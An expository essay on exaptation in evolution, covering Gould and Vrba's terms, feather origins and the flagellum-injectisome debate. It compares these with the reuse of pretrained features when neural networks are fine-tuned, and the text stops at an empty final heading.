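# Exaptation in Evolution and the Reuse of Features in Trained Neural Networks

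## What exaptation is and what feature reuse is

In evolutionary biology, an exaptation is a trait with a current use that natural selection did not shape it for. Bird feathers are the textbook case, since they first appeared on animals that could not fly. Engineers see something that looks similar when they train neural networks. They first train a language model, a program that predicts text, on an enormous body of writing. Then they train it further on a much smaller set of examples to give it a particular behaviour, and this second round often seems to redirect abilities the model learned in the first. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on what counts as reuse in each field, and biologists have argued about what counts in theirs since Darwin.

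### Organs that change their job

Natural selection can build a complicated organ only if every stage is of some use. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin answered this difficulty partly by suggesting that the early stages may have done a different job. His example was the swimbladder, the sac many fish use to control their buoyancy. He thought an organ "originally constructed for one purpose", flotation, could become one for breathing.

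Swim bladders probably evolved from lungs, not lungs from swim bladders as Darwin thought. *A Quantum Model of Exaptation* (Gabora, Scott and Kauffman, 2013) reports the view that swim bladders came from primitive lungs that had begun to collect water. Darwin's general point still holds, but his mistake shows that we can't tell which organ came first from what the two do today.

Darwin had a better example in the skull. The bones of a young mammal's skull are separated by open seams called sutures, which let the head compress during birth. Young birds and reptiles also have sutures, even though they only have to get out of an egg. Darwin concluded that sutures arose from the "laws of growth" and that mammals later took advantage of them in birth.

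### Gould and Vrba's scheme

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) quoted the passage on sutures to show that biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses. In the first, which they traced to George Williams, a feature is an adaptation only if natural selection built it for its current role. In the second, which Walter Bock defended, any feature that helps its owner survive and reproduce is an adaptation, whatever its history. Sutures are an adaptation for birth in Bock's sense but not in Williams's. Gould and Vrba kept "adaptation" for Williams's sense, proposed "aptation" for any useful feature, and coined "exaptation" for useful features that natural selection did not build for their current role.

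In Gould and Vrba's scheme, a trait can reach its present use by three routes. In the first, selection shaped the trait for that use, so the trait is an adaptation and what it does is its function. In the second, selection shaped the trait for one use and it later took on another. Bone may be an example. On one hypothesis, the earliest vertebrates laid down calcium phosphate in the skin to store phosphate, and the mineral came to support the body only much later. In the third, the trait began as a nonaptation, meaning that it was not selected for any use, and was later put to one. Traits that take the second or third route are exaptations. Their recruitment to the new use is called co-option, and what they do in it is called an effect, to distinguish it from a function.

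Gould and Vrba's main example of a nonaptation is the female spotted hyena, whose enlarged clitoris and false scrotum closely resemble the male organs. Hyenas inspect one another's genitals when they meet, and the zoologist Hans Kruuk had inferred that the female structures evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that the structures began as a side effect of high levels of male hormones, and were only later used in the greeting. The same hormones might explain why female spotted hyenas are larger than the males and dominate them. A 1979 study had found equal levels of these hormones in the two sexes, unlike in the other hyenas it examined. Gould and Vrba admitted that the reverse was also possible, with high hormone levels evolving because they enlarged the genitals, and female size and dominance following as side effects. They complained only that nobody had thought to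 check.

A by-product of this kind is also called a spandrel, after the roughly triangular space that an arch leaves beside it whether or not the architect wants one. Gould and Richard Lewontin had brought the word into biology three years earlier. A spandrel becomes an exaptation only once it is useful. Not every nonaptation is a spandrel in the strict sense, since Gould and Vrba also counted as nonaptations stretches of DNA that multiply within the genome without benefiting the body.

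Biologists already had the word "preadaptation" for a part that later takes on a new role. They needed the idea to answer St George Mivart, who had asked in 1871 what use the first stages of a useful structure could be, but they disliked the word because it suggests that evolution prepares for the future. Gould and Vrba agreed and added a logical objection. If an adaptation is by definition built for its current use, a feature cannot be an adaptation, "pre" or otherwise, to a use it does not yet have. They suggested "preaptation" for a potential exaptation that has not yet been recruited for a new use. "Preadaptation" also covered only parts that selection had shaped for an earlier role, and Gould and Vrba wrote that their paper would have been unnecessary if all exaptations had begun that way.

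A co-opted part is seldom perfect for its new role, so selection then modifies it. The arrangement of the bones in a land animal's limbs evolved in water and is an exaptation for walking, but many changes in the shape of those bones and in the muscles around them are secondary adaptations, as Gould and Vrba called them. Most complex organs will be mixtures of exaptations and secondary adaptations.

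### Whether biology needs the word

Critics can object that if every organ is a mixture, the term "exaptation" may not identify anything in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed in 1995, in a line quoted in Live Science's *Exaptation*, that every adaptation goes back to structures that had some other use or none. Mayer (2015), in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, develops the objection using the penguin's flipper. The front legs of certain dinosaurs became adapted for flight, and the wings of certain birds then became adapted for swimming. The flipper's bones are solid, flattened and sharp-edged, and each of these changes makes the bird a better diver. Mayer calls this series of changes "sequential adaptation" and argues that labeling the whole flipper an exaptation ignores its parts and their histories. If the label means only that later adaptations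 build on earlier structures, it applies to every adaptation.

In *Exapting Exaptation*, Larson, Stephens and colleagues (2013) make the more practical objection that most traits face several selective pressures at once, and the balance between them shifts over time, so there is rarely a moment when one use gives way to another. They also counted papers and found that the use of "exapt" and its derivatives in evolutionary biology had declined since 1997 relative to "adapt" and its derivatives. Historians of technology, however, have adopted the term. The change of function is easier to identify in their field, because an inventor who turns a radar magnetron into an oven knows what the magnetron was for. Larson and colleagues would therefore reserve the word for deliberate changes of function, such as those in engineering and in the breeding of domestic animals.

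Defenders of the concept, such as the molecular biologist Joe Thornton, accept that "(virtually) everything is a modification of some previous form", as he told Quanta Magazine for *Evolution as Opportunist* (2013). In his view, what matters is what selection acted on. If mutations let an enzyme break down a pesticide in the environment and selection spreads them, the new ability is an adaptation. If a hormone that regulated one process comes to regulate a second, its fitness for the second is an exaptation, because selection did not produce the hormone for that role.

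Lloyd and Gould (2017), in *Exaptation Revisited*, define exaptation relative to a particular use. A trait that selection shaped for one use cannot be an exaptation for that use, though it can be one for another. They also correct a 1982 sentence that had allowed adaptation and exaptation to overlap. Their definition covers most of Mayer's case. The sharp edge of the penguin's flipper is an adaptation for diving, and the penguin's inherited forelimb is an exaptation for diving.

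Mayer could reply that this merely renames his sequence of adaptations, and for the penguin he would be right. But his alternative works less well for the hyena example, or for any trait that began as a by-product, because every step in a sequence of adaptations is a product of selection. He says he dislikes the term "exaptation" because it suggests non-adaptive processes where he sees none. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often useful traits start out unselected, a factual question that their present usefulness can't settle. Watching mammal births, for example, would show only that skull sutures help. Comparison with birds and reptiles was needed to show that the sutures were there already. Gould and Vrba are right that a trait's origin and its current use need separate evidence, whether or not their terms survive.

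Evidence about origins is often missing, though. Mark Norell, a palaeontologist who studied with Vrba, told Quanta Magazine that a historical incident is "not something you can test".

### Measuring unselected potential

In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) simulated evolutionary history instead of relying on the historical record. They studied metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the molecules of a living body. For each network, they asked whether it was viable on a given food, meaning that it could make everything a cell needs with that food as its only carbon source.

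A standard technique called flux balance analysis predicts the answer. It represents the reactions as a matrix S, which records how much of each molecule each reaction consumes or produces, and the rates of the reactions as a vector v. In a steady state nothing piles up or runs out, so

Sv = 0, with a ≤ v ≤ b,

where a and b are the lowest and highest rates that each reaction allows. A computer then looks for the rates that maximise the production of biomass. If the network can make all 63 essential building blocks, it is viable.

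Barve and Wagner started with the metabolic network of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which has 1,397 reactions. At each step, their program added a random reaction from a catalogue of 5,906 and deleted another at random, accepting the deletion only if the network could still support life on glucose. The program stored the network after 5,000 such swaps, more than enough to erase the resemblance to *E. coli*, and continued until it had 500 networks. Barve and Wagner then tested each network on 49 other carbon sources. No step had checked for viability on these, so viability on any of them had to be a by-product.

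Of the 500 networks, 96 percent could live on at least one additional source. The average was 4.86 additional sources, with a standard deviation of 2.83, and more than a third of the networks could use six or more. The "up to 44" additional sources mentioned in the abstract are all those that at least one network in the sample could use, and no single network came near that number. Glucose was a typical required source. Networks that had to live on acetate could use an average of 9.75 additional sources, while those that had to live on adenosine could use only 0.27.

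Chemical closeness explains some of this. A network built for one food is more likely to be able to use another if fewer reactions separate the two, but the correlation is loose (−0.42). Glucose-6-phosphate is one reaction away from glucose, but 114 of the 500 glucose networks could not support life on it because they processed glucose by a route that bypassed it. Larger networks also had more unselected abilities, in samples of networks with 400 to 1,600 reactions.

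Spare reactions only partly explain these unselected abilities. In *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, Hosseini and Wagner (2016) tested all of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible subsets of a 51-reaction system on ten carbon sources. Of the subsets viable on glucose, 95 percent were also viable on at least one other source. Even among minimal networks, which fail if they lose any single reaction, 154 of the 161 viable on glucose were viable on another source, though only 16 of the 76 viable on acetate were. Most networks of any size that were viable on α-ketoglutarate were viable on no other source. Another simulation study, *Phenotypic constraints promote latent versatility and carbon efficiency in metabolic networks* (2014), found that a random network with as many reactions as a model of *E. coli* matched the bacterium's full range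 of environments once it was required to survive in about 100 of them.

These figures measure potential, and they depend on some generous assumptions. Barve and Wagner never replaced the reactions that carry nutrients into the cell, so every simulated network kept the transporters of *E. coli*, and *E. coli* can live on all 50 foods. They concede that missing transporters would lower the count. Other choices made the count lower than it could have been. For example, the average for glucose rose to 20.6 when the program could add only reactions that connected to the existing network, although that procedure no longer samples the possibilities evenly.

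Wagner (2017) describes a living example, a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* that researchers evolved in the laboratory to use the sugar xylose. It grew equally well on arabinose, a sugar that its environment did not contain and its ancestor could not use. One strain is little evidence of how often this happens, and simulations cannot show how many actual traits began this way. But the results make it hard to treat usefulness that was not selected for as a curiosity.

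### How a network gets its features

A neural network is in one respect easier to study than an animal such as a hyena, because its whole history can be saved on a disk. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A series of layers transforms these vectors using stored numbers called weights. The intermediate vectors are called activations. The model then outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

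The weights start out random. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest phase, the network sees text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p(next token | tokens so far),

where θ stands for all the weights together. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the token that in fact came next. For every weight the algorithm works out which small change would lower the loss, makes it, and repeats this a great many times. Nobody specifies that the network should represent grammar or a writer's mood. Representations of such things form because they help with prediction.

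Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights, using a narrower set of examples or rewards for certain outputs. Post-training is all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Fine-tuning starts from a working network and usually changes it far less than pretraining did. We would therefore expect much of the network's existing structure to remain, which is a reason to look for reuse but doesn't show that reuse occurs.

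The parts of a network that might be reused are features and circuits. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property, such as the text being in French. If h is an activation vector and d is a unit vector in that direction, the dot product h·d roughly measures how strongly the property is present. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one well-known circuit, one component marks each token with the token before it. A second component uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

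Features are hard to see directly, because single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a long list of candidate directions,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

with b a constant vector, under a penalty that keeps most of the strengths f at zero. Researchers then read the passages on which a given direction is strongest and guess what it stands for. The guess may be wrong, the reconstruction is never perfect, and an autoencoder with a longer list may split one feature into several.

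Researchers can test such a guess by steering. While the network runs, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations, or remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h·d)d, and observe the effect on the output. If adding the "French" direction changes an English answer to French, that is some evidence that the label is right.

Feature reuse occurs when fine-tuning uses a feature from pretraining for a new behaviour. In Gould and Vrba's terms, this mostly resembles the co-option of an earlier adaptation, since the feature originally served prediction. The counterpart of a nonaptation would be a direction that arose in pretraining without helping prediction. One could test for this by removing a direction from the pretrained model and checking that the loss does not change, an experiment that is impossible with extinct animals. The restricted definition that Larson and colleagues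 favour only partly fits fine-tuning. Engineers choose the new behaviour deliberately, but the old features that serve it are selected by the training algorithm, which has no more foresight than natural selection.

Gabora and colleagues made this comparison in 2013, writing that exaptation has analogues in artificial intelligence. They named transfer learning, the use of what a system learned on one task to help it with another, but thought its results came mostly from contrived scenarios and rarely helped in real applications. That judgement no longer holds, since pretraining followed by fine-tuning is now the usual way to build a language model. They also used "exaptation", "preadaptation" and "co-option" as near synonyms, so their analogy covers the reuse of things already learned for a purpose, but not by-products.

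### Three tests of reuse

A claim of reuse, about an animal or about a network, has to pass three tests.

The part must have existed before its new function. Biologists check this by examining fossils or comparing related species, as Darwin did with birds and reptiles. For a network, researchers can look for the feature in the saved pretrained model. This is easier than finding fossils, but among tens of thousands of candidate directions, some direction will resemble almost any feature by chance. A convincing match should respond to the same inputs in the pretrained model and the later one, and it should be closer than the matches given by randomly picked directions.

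The new function must also depend on the part. A gene may be active in a growing organ without contributing to it, and a feature may be active during a behaviour that would occur without it. To test this, biologists disable the gene and network researchers remove the feature's direction. Adding the direction shows that the feature can produce the behaviour, but not whether the network ordinarily uses it. Removal can also mislead. Other components may take over and hide a real dependence, or the part may still be doing its old job, so that removing it harms the whole system, including the new function. In a network, comparing the damage to the new behaviour with the damage to ordinary prediction helps detect this general harm.

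Finally, fine-tuning must not have rebuilt the part from scratch. It might wipe out a feature and form a similar one in its place, much as separate lineages can evolve similar organs. To check, one can measure how far the feature's direction has turned and how much the weights that compute it have changed, or freeze those weights and see whether the behaviour still appears. One can also train a network with random initial weights on the fine-tuning data alone. If it learns the behaviour as quickly as the pretrained network did, pretraining contributed little.

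Passing this last test is a matter of degree. Wagner (2020) ranks exaptations by how much change they require. A forelimb needs extensive remodelling to become a bat's wing. A crystallin, one of the proteins that focus light in the eye, may only need its gene switched on in the lens, and an enzyme that happens to break down a second antibiotic needs no genetic change. Somewhere towards the bat's end of this range, it becomes more informative to follow Mayer and speak of a new adaptation built on old material. Neither field has an agreed threshold for this, so a claim of reuse should include an estimate of how much changed.

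## Feathers and successive changes of function

When Gould and Vrba published their paper in 1982, the evidence about feathers was limited. The earliest known bird, *Archaeopteryx*, was thoroughly covered in feathers, but its skeleton was fit for only the simplest flight. Many biologists inferred that feathers had first evolved for warmth. Gould and Vrba used this account as an illustration without endorsing it, and they wrote that the discovery of a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle whether early feathers were exaptations for flight.

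Palaeontologists began describing feathered dinosaurs in the 1990s, mostly from Early Cretaceous rocks in China. Xu and Barrett (2025), in *The origin and early evolution of feathers*, conclude from these fossils that feathers appeared before both birds and flight. If birds and a distant flightless relative have the same kind of feather, their common ancestor probably had it too, so the fossils can support this conclusion even though nobody can prove that any one of these animals was an ancestor of birds.

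### Four kinds of feather

A wing feather of a living bird has a central shaft, the rachis, with barbs branching from both sides. The barbs have smaller branches called barbules, whose hooklets fasten neighbouring barbs together into a flat surface, the vane. The feather grows from a follicle, a small pit in the skin.

Theropods, the mostly meat-eating, two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend, show how this structure built up. The simplest feathers are single filaments. The earliest-branching theropod known to have them is *Sciurumimus*, from the Late Jurassic of Germany. *Juravenator* also had single filaments, as did the tyrannosaur relative *Yutyrannus* and the plant-eater *Beipiaosaurus*, though the filaments of the last two are unusually broad. Branched filaments come next, in *Sinosauropteryx* and in *Dilong*, another tyrannosaur relative. Some of these feathers branch from a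 single point, and others branch off two sides.

Feathers with vanes first appear in Pennaraptora, the group of birds and their close relatives. At first the vanes were symmetrical, equally wide on both sides of the shaft, as in the tail of *Similicaudipteryx* and the wings of *Anchiornis*. Asymmetrical vanes, narrower on one side, appear at the base of Paraves, a smaller group within Pennaraptora that includes birds. *Microraptor* had asymmetrical vanes even on its feet.

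Palaeontologists infer this order from where each form first appears on the family tree, not from the ages of the fossils, because simple feathers persisted in some lineages long after others had evolved vanes. *Anchiornis*, which had vaned feathers, lived about 160 million years ago, more than 20 million years before *Sinosauropteryx*, which had simpler ones.

The growth of feathers in living birds supports the same order. Developmental biologists have proposed a sequence in which a filament branches, then gains a rachis, and finally forms a vane. Different molecular signals control different parts of the feather. The protein Wnt3a helps to position the rachis, for example, and retinoic acid helps to make the vane asymmetrical. Evolution could therefore have added these steps one at a time.

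The boundary between single and branched filaments is the least certain. Overlapping filaments in a flattened fossil can look like branches, and so can a filament that frayed as it decayed. Xu and Barrett want more evidence before they accept some of the reported branching, but this uncertainty doesn't affect the overall order.

### What the early feathers did

The order in which feather forms evolved is well established, but when they served which uses is mostly inferred. A single filament cannot hold an animal in the air, but it could help keep the animal warm, hide it or make it conspicuous, or do more than one of these at once.

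The evidence that early feathers provided warmth is indirect. One model of heat loss suggests that the small early theropod *Coelophysis* might have needed a covering of filaments, but no fossil shows whether it had one. Fossils offer more evidence for display. *Sciurumimus* had a crest of filaments along its tail, and the broad filaments of *Yutyrannus* and *Beipiaosaurus* were probably ornaments. The fossils do not establish the familiar account that feathers evolved for warmth and only later for display, though it may be right.

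Research on dinosaur skin adds another reason for doubt. *Psittacosaurus* belonged to the ornithischians, a dinosaur branch separate from the theropods, and had bristles on its tail and scales over most of its body. *Cellular structure of dinosaur scales reveals retention of reptile-type skin* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes scaly skin from the chest and belly of a young *Psittacosaurus*. The tough outer layer was 25 to 60 micrometres thick, compared with 5 to 10 in the feathered skin of most living birds, and its flattened cells had fused at their edges as they do in reptiles. Yang and colleagues propose that early feathers were sparse and confined to a few parts of the body, while scaly skin still protected the rest from abrasion, drying and infection.

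If Yang and colleagues are right, it is doubtful that feathers first served to keep animals warm, because a few bristles on a tail hold in very little heat. The argument depends on counting the bristles as feathers. The researchers also had no feathered skin from this specimen, so they had to assume that the skin under the bristles was more like a bird's.

Branched filaments could have the same uses as single ones. Researchers have reported melanosomes, microscopic bodies containing the pigment melanin, in the feathers of *Sinosauropteryx*, which suggests that colour already mattered. Xu and Barrett caution that nobody has yet confirmed the identification chemically.

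Vaned feathers offered a broad surface, and there are many proposals for how it was used. *How the Adaptation Got its Start* (Thanukos, 2009) lists sheltering eggs and young, attracting mates, and getting a better grip while running up a slope with flapping arms. The palaeontologist John Ostrom suggested that larger feathers on the hands helped the ancestors of *Archaeopteryx* to catch insects. We cannot tell from the fossils which of these proposals is right. Melanosomes became more varied at the base of Pennaraptora, which may reflect more signalling or a change in metabolism. Long, strong arms and larger visual regions of the brain appeared at about the same point, so some ability to fly may have begun there too.

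Flight is the most likely use of asymmetrical vanes, because living birds that fly have them on their wing feathers. Even this is an inference from living animals to extinct ones.

### Pigment in a pterosaur

Some of the most detailed evidence for display comes from outside the dinosaurs. Pterosaurs, flying reptiles related to dinosaurs, had wings made of skin, and some also had short filaments on their bodies. *Pterosaur melanosomes support signalling functions for early feathers* (Cincotta, Nicolaï and colleagues, 2022) describes part of the skull of *Tupandactylus*, a crested pterosaur from the Early Cretaceous of Brazil. The back of the skull had single filaments about 30 millimetres long and branched ones 2 to 5 millimetres long. The researchers took 22 samples from the filaments and the skin of the crest, and measured 2,994 melanosomes under an electron microscope.

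The shape of the melanosomes differed between tissues. In the single filaments, the average melanosome was 848 nanometres long and 255 wide, a ratio of more than three to one. In the branched filaments it was 794 by 303, and in the upper part of the crest it was much rounder, at 649 by 400.

Melanosome shape is linked to visible colour in birds but does not determine it in the skin of living reptiles, where many colours come from other pigments. An animal that made differently shaped melanosomes in its filaments and its skin was therefore probably colouring them differently, which it had no need to do if the filaments were only for warmth. Earlier studies of pterosaur fossils had found only rounded or oval melanosomes, which fitted the view that early feathers were mainly insulation.

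The step from colour to signalling is less certain. Colour can also camouflage an animal, and Cincotta and colleagues acknowledge that changes in metabolism and immunity as animals became warm-blooded could have altered their melanosomes. All the measurements come from one individual. The differences between its tissues were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the test treated every melanosome as an independent observation. The measurements are good evidence that this animal's tissues differed, but much weaker evidence about pterosaurs in general.

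Palaeontologists also disagree about whether the filaments are feathers. David Unwin and David Martill argued in 2020 that overlap or decay could explain the branching reported in other pterosaurs. Cincotta and colleagues reply that many of the branched filaments in their specimen lie alone, so overlap cannot explain them. They add that decay would fray filaments at random, whereas the branched ones all have much the same form. The branches also leave the shaft along almost its whole length, as barbs do in a bird's feather.

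Xu and Barrett think the pterosaur filaments look more like early feathers than like modified scales, but they want the branching to be better documented. Evidence of a follicle would be decisive. The bristly "beard" on a wild turkey's chest is branched and contains feather proteins, but biologists do not count it as feathers because it has no follicles. The lack of a follicle would be less conclusive, since the earliest feathers may not have had follicles either. Part of the disagreement is about how to define a feather.

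The remaining question is whether the filaments of pterosaurs and dinosaurs have a single origin. If they do, feathers go back about 245 million years and many later lineages lost them. Otherwise, feathers began among theropods in the Early Jurassic, and pterosaurs and ornithischians evolved their filaments independently, perhaps with the help of genes that all three groups had inherited. The statistical reconstruction by Cincotta and colleagues favours a single origin. But several groups near the base of the family tree have no known preserved skin, and filaments are easy to miss. Only one of hundreds of well-preserved *Psittacosaurus* specimens has the tail bristles.

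The theropod sequence doesn't depend on whether pterosaur filaments evolved separately from feathers. If they did, though, pterosaur pigments offer at best an analogy for the function of the first theropod feathers.

### Vanes without flight

Vaned feathers on a dinosaur's arms are not enough to conclude that it could fly, as *Anchiornis* illustrates. SciTechDaily reported that Yosef Kiat and colleagues (2025) examined nine fossils from eastern China in which the wing feathers had kept their colours, white with a black spot at the tip. The spots of fully grown feathers formed a continuous line along the edge of the wing. A growing feather was shorter, so its spot was out of line, and the researchers could tell which feathers each animal was replacing when it died.

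Birds that depend on flight replace their wing feathers gradually and in the same order on both sides, so they can keep flying. Flightless birds moult much less regularly. The growing feathers of *Anchiornis* showed no orderly pattern, and Kiat concluded that it was probably flightless. This inference relies on living birds, however, and an animal that flew a little but did not depend on flight might also have survived an irregular moult.

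Even if *Anchiornis* was flightless, its ancestors may have flown. Kiat thinks that feathers for flight may have evolved earlier in Pennaraptora and that *Anchiornis* may have lost the ability to fly, as ostriches and penguins did. In that case, its wings would provide little evidence of what vanes were for before flight. The simple filaments of theropods more distantly related to birds are still stronger evidence that feathers evolved before flight.

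A feather in amber suggests that the modern vane did not evolve all at once. According to IBTimes UK's *99-Million-Year-Old Feather Trapped in Amber Challenges Scientists' Understanding of Flight Evolution*, a 2026 study of a specimen from Myanmar found that the large feather had a modern outline but no hooklets to join its barbs. Its shaft had a thickened upper wall but no lower wall or internal cavity. In computer simulations, this open shaft bent considerably more in moving air than a solid cylinder did. Although the feather looks like a flight feather, it would have made a poor aerodynamic surface.

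The feather was found without bones. The researchers think it most likely belonged to a pennaraptoran dinosaur outside the bird lineage, and they cannot tell what it was used for. They also conclude that the outline of the modern feather evolved before its fine structure. A single feather is weak evidence for this order, especially since it is tens of millions of years younger than *Archaeopteryx*. Its owner could have inherited an early type of feather, or its ancestors could have had hooklets and lost them. In both cases, the fossil shows that a feather can have a modern outline without hooklets.

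Dinosaurs may have co-opted feathers for flight more than once. *Discovery of Exquisite Feathered Dinosaur in China* (Cockerill, 2026) describes *Norellraptor*, a relative of *Microraptor* that could probably fly. Xuri Wang and colleagues, who named it, found that flight-related features had appeared in a different order in its lineage than in the lineage of birds, which suggests that the two evolved flight independently. One fossil is not enough to establish this, but if Wang and colleagues are right, feathers that had evolved for other reasons made flight possible for at least two groups.

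### How selection reshaped the feather

Feathers can be an exaptation for flight even if we never learn what they first did, because fossils show that feathers came before flight. They also provide an answer, at least for the wing, to Mivart's question about what use the first stages of a structure could be. Simple filaments lasted for tens of millions of years in animals that never flew, so they were probably useful, though they could also have persisted as a harmless by-product.

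Gould and Vrba's scenario shows how such uses can build on one another. Selection for warmth produces feathers, which happen to help in catching insects. Selection for catching insects then enlarges the feathers on the arms, which makes them useful for flight, and selection for flight alters the feathers, the skeleton and the nervous control of the wings. Catching insects is now only one of several candidates for the middle step, but the argument works with any of the others. At each step, selection improves the part for its present use, and the improved part happens to suit the next use. The earlier use can also continue, as feathers still keep birds warm.

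Selection for a new use can also make a part less suited to an old one. Male barn swallows have tail streamers longer than is best for manoeuvring, and Thanukos attributes the extra length to selection by females. The basic tail feather is an exaptation for attracting mates, while its present length is an adaptation for the same use.

Sometimes a part takes on a new function with hardly any change in form. The black heron of Africa hunts by standing in shallow water and spreading its wings forward into a canopy, which shades the water so that the heron can see the fish. Gould and Vrba reported that its wings and feathers do not seem to differ from those of close relatives that hunt in other ways. Selection appears to have shaped the heron's posture and the nervous control behind it but left the wing unchanged.

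## The bacterial flagellum and the co-option reply to irreducible complexity

In his 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*, the biochemist Michael Behe applied Mivart's question about the first stages of useful structures to molecules. He called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when it loses any one of them. His everyday example was a mousetrap. He later argued that a spring or a platform alone would not catch mice, and that adding one more piece would not make it a trap. His best-known biological example is the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that many bacteria use to swim.

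Behe thought such systems pointed to an intelligent designer. Almost all biologists reject that conclusion, and in 2005 a federal judge ruled against a school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, that wanted pupils to hear about intelligent design as an alternative to evolution. The argument is still worth examining because co-option is the main reply to it.

### Behe's argument

Applied to the flagellum, the argument runs as follows:

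1. Natural selection can preserve a partly built system only if that system is already useful.
2. A flagellum that lacks any of its parts cannot propel a bacterium.
3. The flagellum's precursors lacked some of its parts, so they could not propel a bacterium.
4. A precursor that could not propel a bacterium was of no use.
5. Natural selection therefore cannot have built the flagellum in small steps.

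The co-option reply denies premise 4. A precursor might have done something other than swimming, and selection could have preserved it for that. Behe claimed that selection could not produce an irreducibly complex system directly, by improving the same function throughout, but he conceded that an indirect route was possible. He thought such routes became far less likely as systems became more complex. His version of premise 4 is therefore a claim about probability, and without it the argument establishes only that the flagellum did not evolve through improvements to a less effective flagellum.

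There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3. As the University of Utah's *Irreducible Complexity* explains, showing that an organ fails without one of its parts is not enough. A part can begin as an improvement and become essential later, once the rest of the body depends on it. Lungs were an extra source of oxygen for early fish that also had gills, but mammals cannot live without lungs.

### Two machines with one export apparatus

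In bacteria with two membranes, the flagellum begins at the inner one, where a motor turns a rod. The rod passes through the outer membrane and connects to a hook, which turns a long filament made of a protein called flagellin. The filament grows at its far end, so new flagellin must travel there from inside the cell. An export apparatus at the base feeds it into a channel. The apparatus includes an ATPase, an enzyme that splits ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, and helps unfold the proteins before they leave.

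*Salmonella*, *Yersinia* and many other bacteria have a second machine with an export apparatus very similar to the flagellum's. Biologists usually call this machine the type III secretion system, but they also use that name for the flagellum's export apparatus, so "injectisome" is less ambiguous. The injectisome delivers proteins from the bacterium into animal or plant cells, often to infect them. It has no motor, and it has a needle or a flexible tube where the flagellum has a hook and filament. It passes through the outer membrane in a ring of proteins called secretins, while the flagellum's ring there is made of an unrelated protein.

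Abby and Rocha (2012), in *The Non-Flagellar Type III Secretion System Evolved from the Bacterial Flagellum*, list 13 proteins that all or nearly all injectisomes contain. Nine of them have clear relatives in the flagellum, and two more have counterparts there with a similar structure and function. The overlap is greatest in the export apparatus. Cavalier-Smith (2006), in *Rooting the tree of life by transition analyses*, counts eight proteins in the flagellum's export apparatus. The injectisome has seven of them, and some flagella seem to work without the eighth.

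### The reply from working parts

Kenneth Miller, a biologist at Brown University, testified against the Dover school board. In *Ken Miller's Guest Post, Part Two*, he writes that he and his colleagues showed in court that parts of Behe's systems have "perfectly functional roles" of their own. His example for the flagellum was the injectisome, which has only some of the flagellum's parts and cannot propel a cell, but is still useful to the bacteria that have it.

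Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke argued in a 2006 review that a model of how the flagellum evolved needs no great conceptual leaps. Matzke announced the review in The Panda's Thumb's *Flagellum evolution in Nature Reviews Microbiology* (2006). He had already proposed such a model in TalkDesign's *Evolution in (Brownian) space*. It begins with an export apparatus, which becomes a secretion system and then a structure for sticking to surfaces. That structure grows into a longer fibre, which starts to move the cell in no particular direction, and finally the cell becomes able to steer. To show that selection could have preserved each stage, Matzke pointed to a living system that does something comparable.

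Other parts of the flagellum have relatives elsewhere. In *Bacterial flagellar diversity and evolution*, Snyder, Loman and colleagues report structural evidence that a protein in the motor is related to one that carries magnesium across membranes. They also describe the flagellum's ATPase as dispensable, which suggests that premise 2 is not true of every part. But they warn that the distribution of flagellar genes among bacteria doesn't fit simple models of the flagellum's evolution.

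Supporters of intelligent design object that Miller's reply misses the point. *Responding to Criticisms of Irreducible Complexity of the Bacterial Flagellum* calls it a straw man, arguing that irreducible complexity is about whether a system could evolve step by step, not whether its parts have other uses. Showing that the parts have other uses does not show how the system evolved. But Behe's argument depends on the precursors having been useless or nearly so, and a working subset of the parts is evidence against that.

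### Which machine came first

People who make this reply often go further and claim that the injectisome was an actual stage in the evolution of the flagellum. The flagellum might have descended from the injectisome, the injectisome from the flagellum, or both from a different, older system. To test the claim, Abby and Rocha searched 1,385 genomes and identified 699 flagella and 222 injectisomes.

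A family tree of the shared proteins shows which are most closely related, but finding where the tree begins requires a more distant relative. Only the ATPase has similar enough relatives outside the two machines. These are enzymes that make ATP or use it to pump protons. When Abby and Rocha added them to the tree, the injectisome ATPases formed a single branch within the flagellar ones. They rebuilt the tree about 1,000 times from random resamplings of the data, a standard check on how much a result depends on a few positions in the protein. The flagellum came first in 84 percent of these trees, and in more than 72 percent when they used a larger set of sequences.

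This alone is modest support, since it comes from 296 positions in one protein, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Flagella occur in far more groups of bacteria than injectisomes do, including bacteria with a single membrane. Injectisomes also acquired their secretins from other cell machinery at least three separate times. The simplest explanation is that the last common ancestor of injectisomes had no secretin, in which case it probably could not deliver proteins into another cell.

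Some soil bacteria of the order Myxococcales may preserve something close to an intermediate between the flagellum and the injectisome. Their version lacks proteins that a flagellum needs to work, and it also lacks the injectisome's secretin and main needle protein. Abby and Rocha found it in seven related genomes, with the genes in a conserved order, although these species separated long ago. Useless genes would probably have degenerated by now, so the system presumably has a function, but nobody knows what it is. Researchers had previously taken it for a decaying injectisome.

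Abby and Rocha infer that a flagellum first lost the parts needed for swimming but kept the ability to move proteins across a membrane. Its descendants then gained secretins and other parts, and adapted to different hosts. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the export apparatus is an exaptation for injecting proteins, and many of the later changes are secondary adaptations. *The Ecological Role of Type Three Secretion Systems*, a 2017 review, accepts this history. *Secretion systems shaping host–pathogen interactions in Burkholderia species*, from 2026, mentions only that the two machines share ancestry.

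### What is left of the reply

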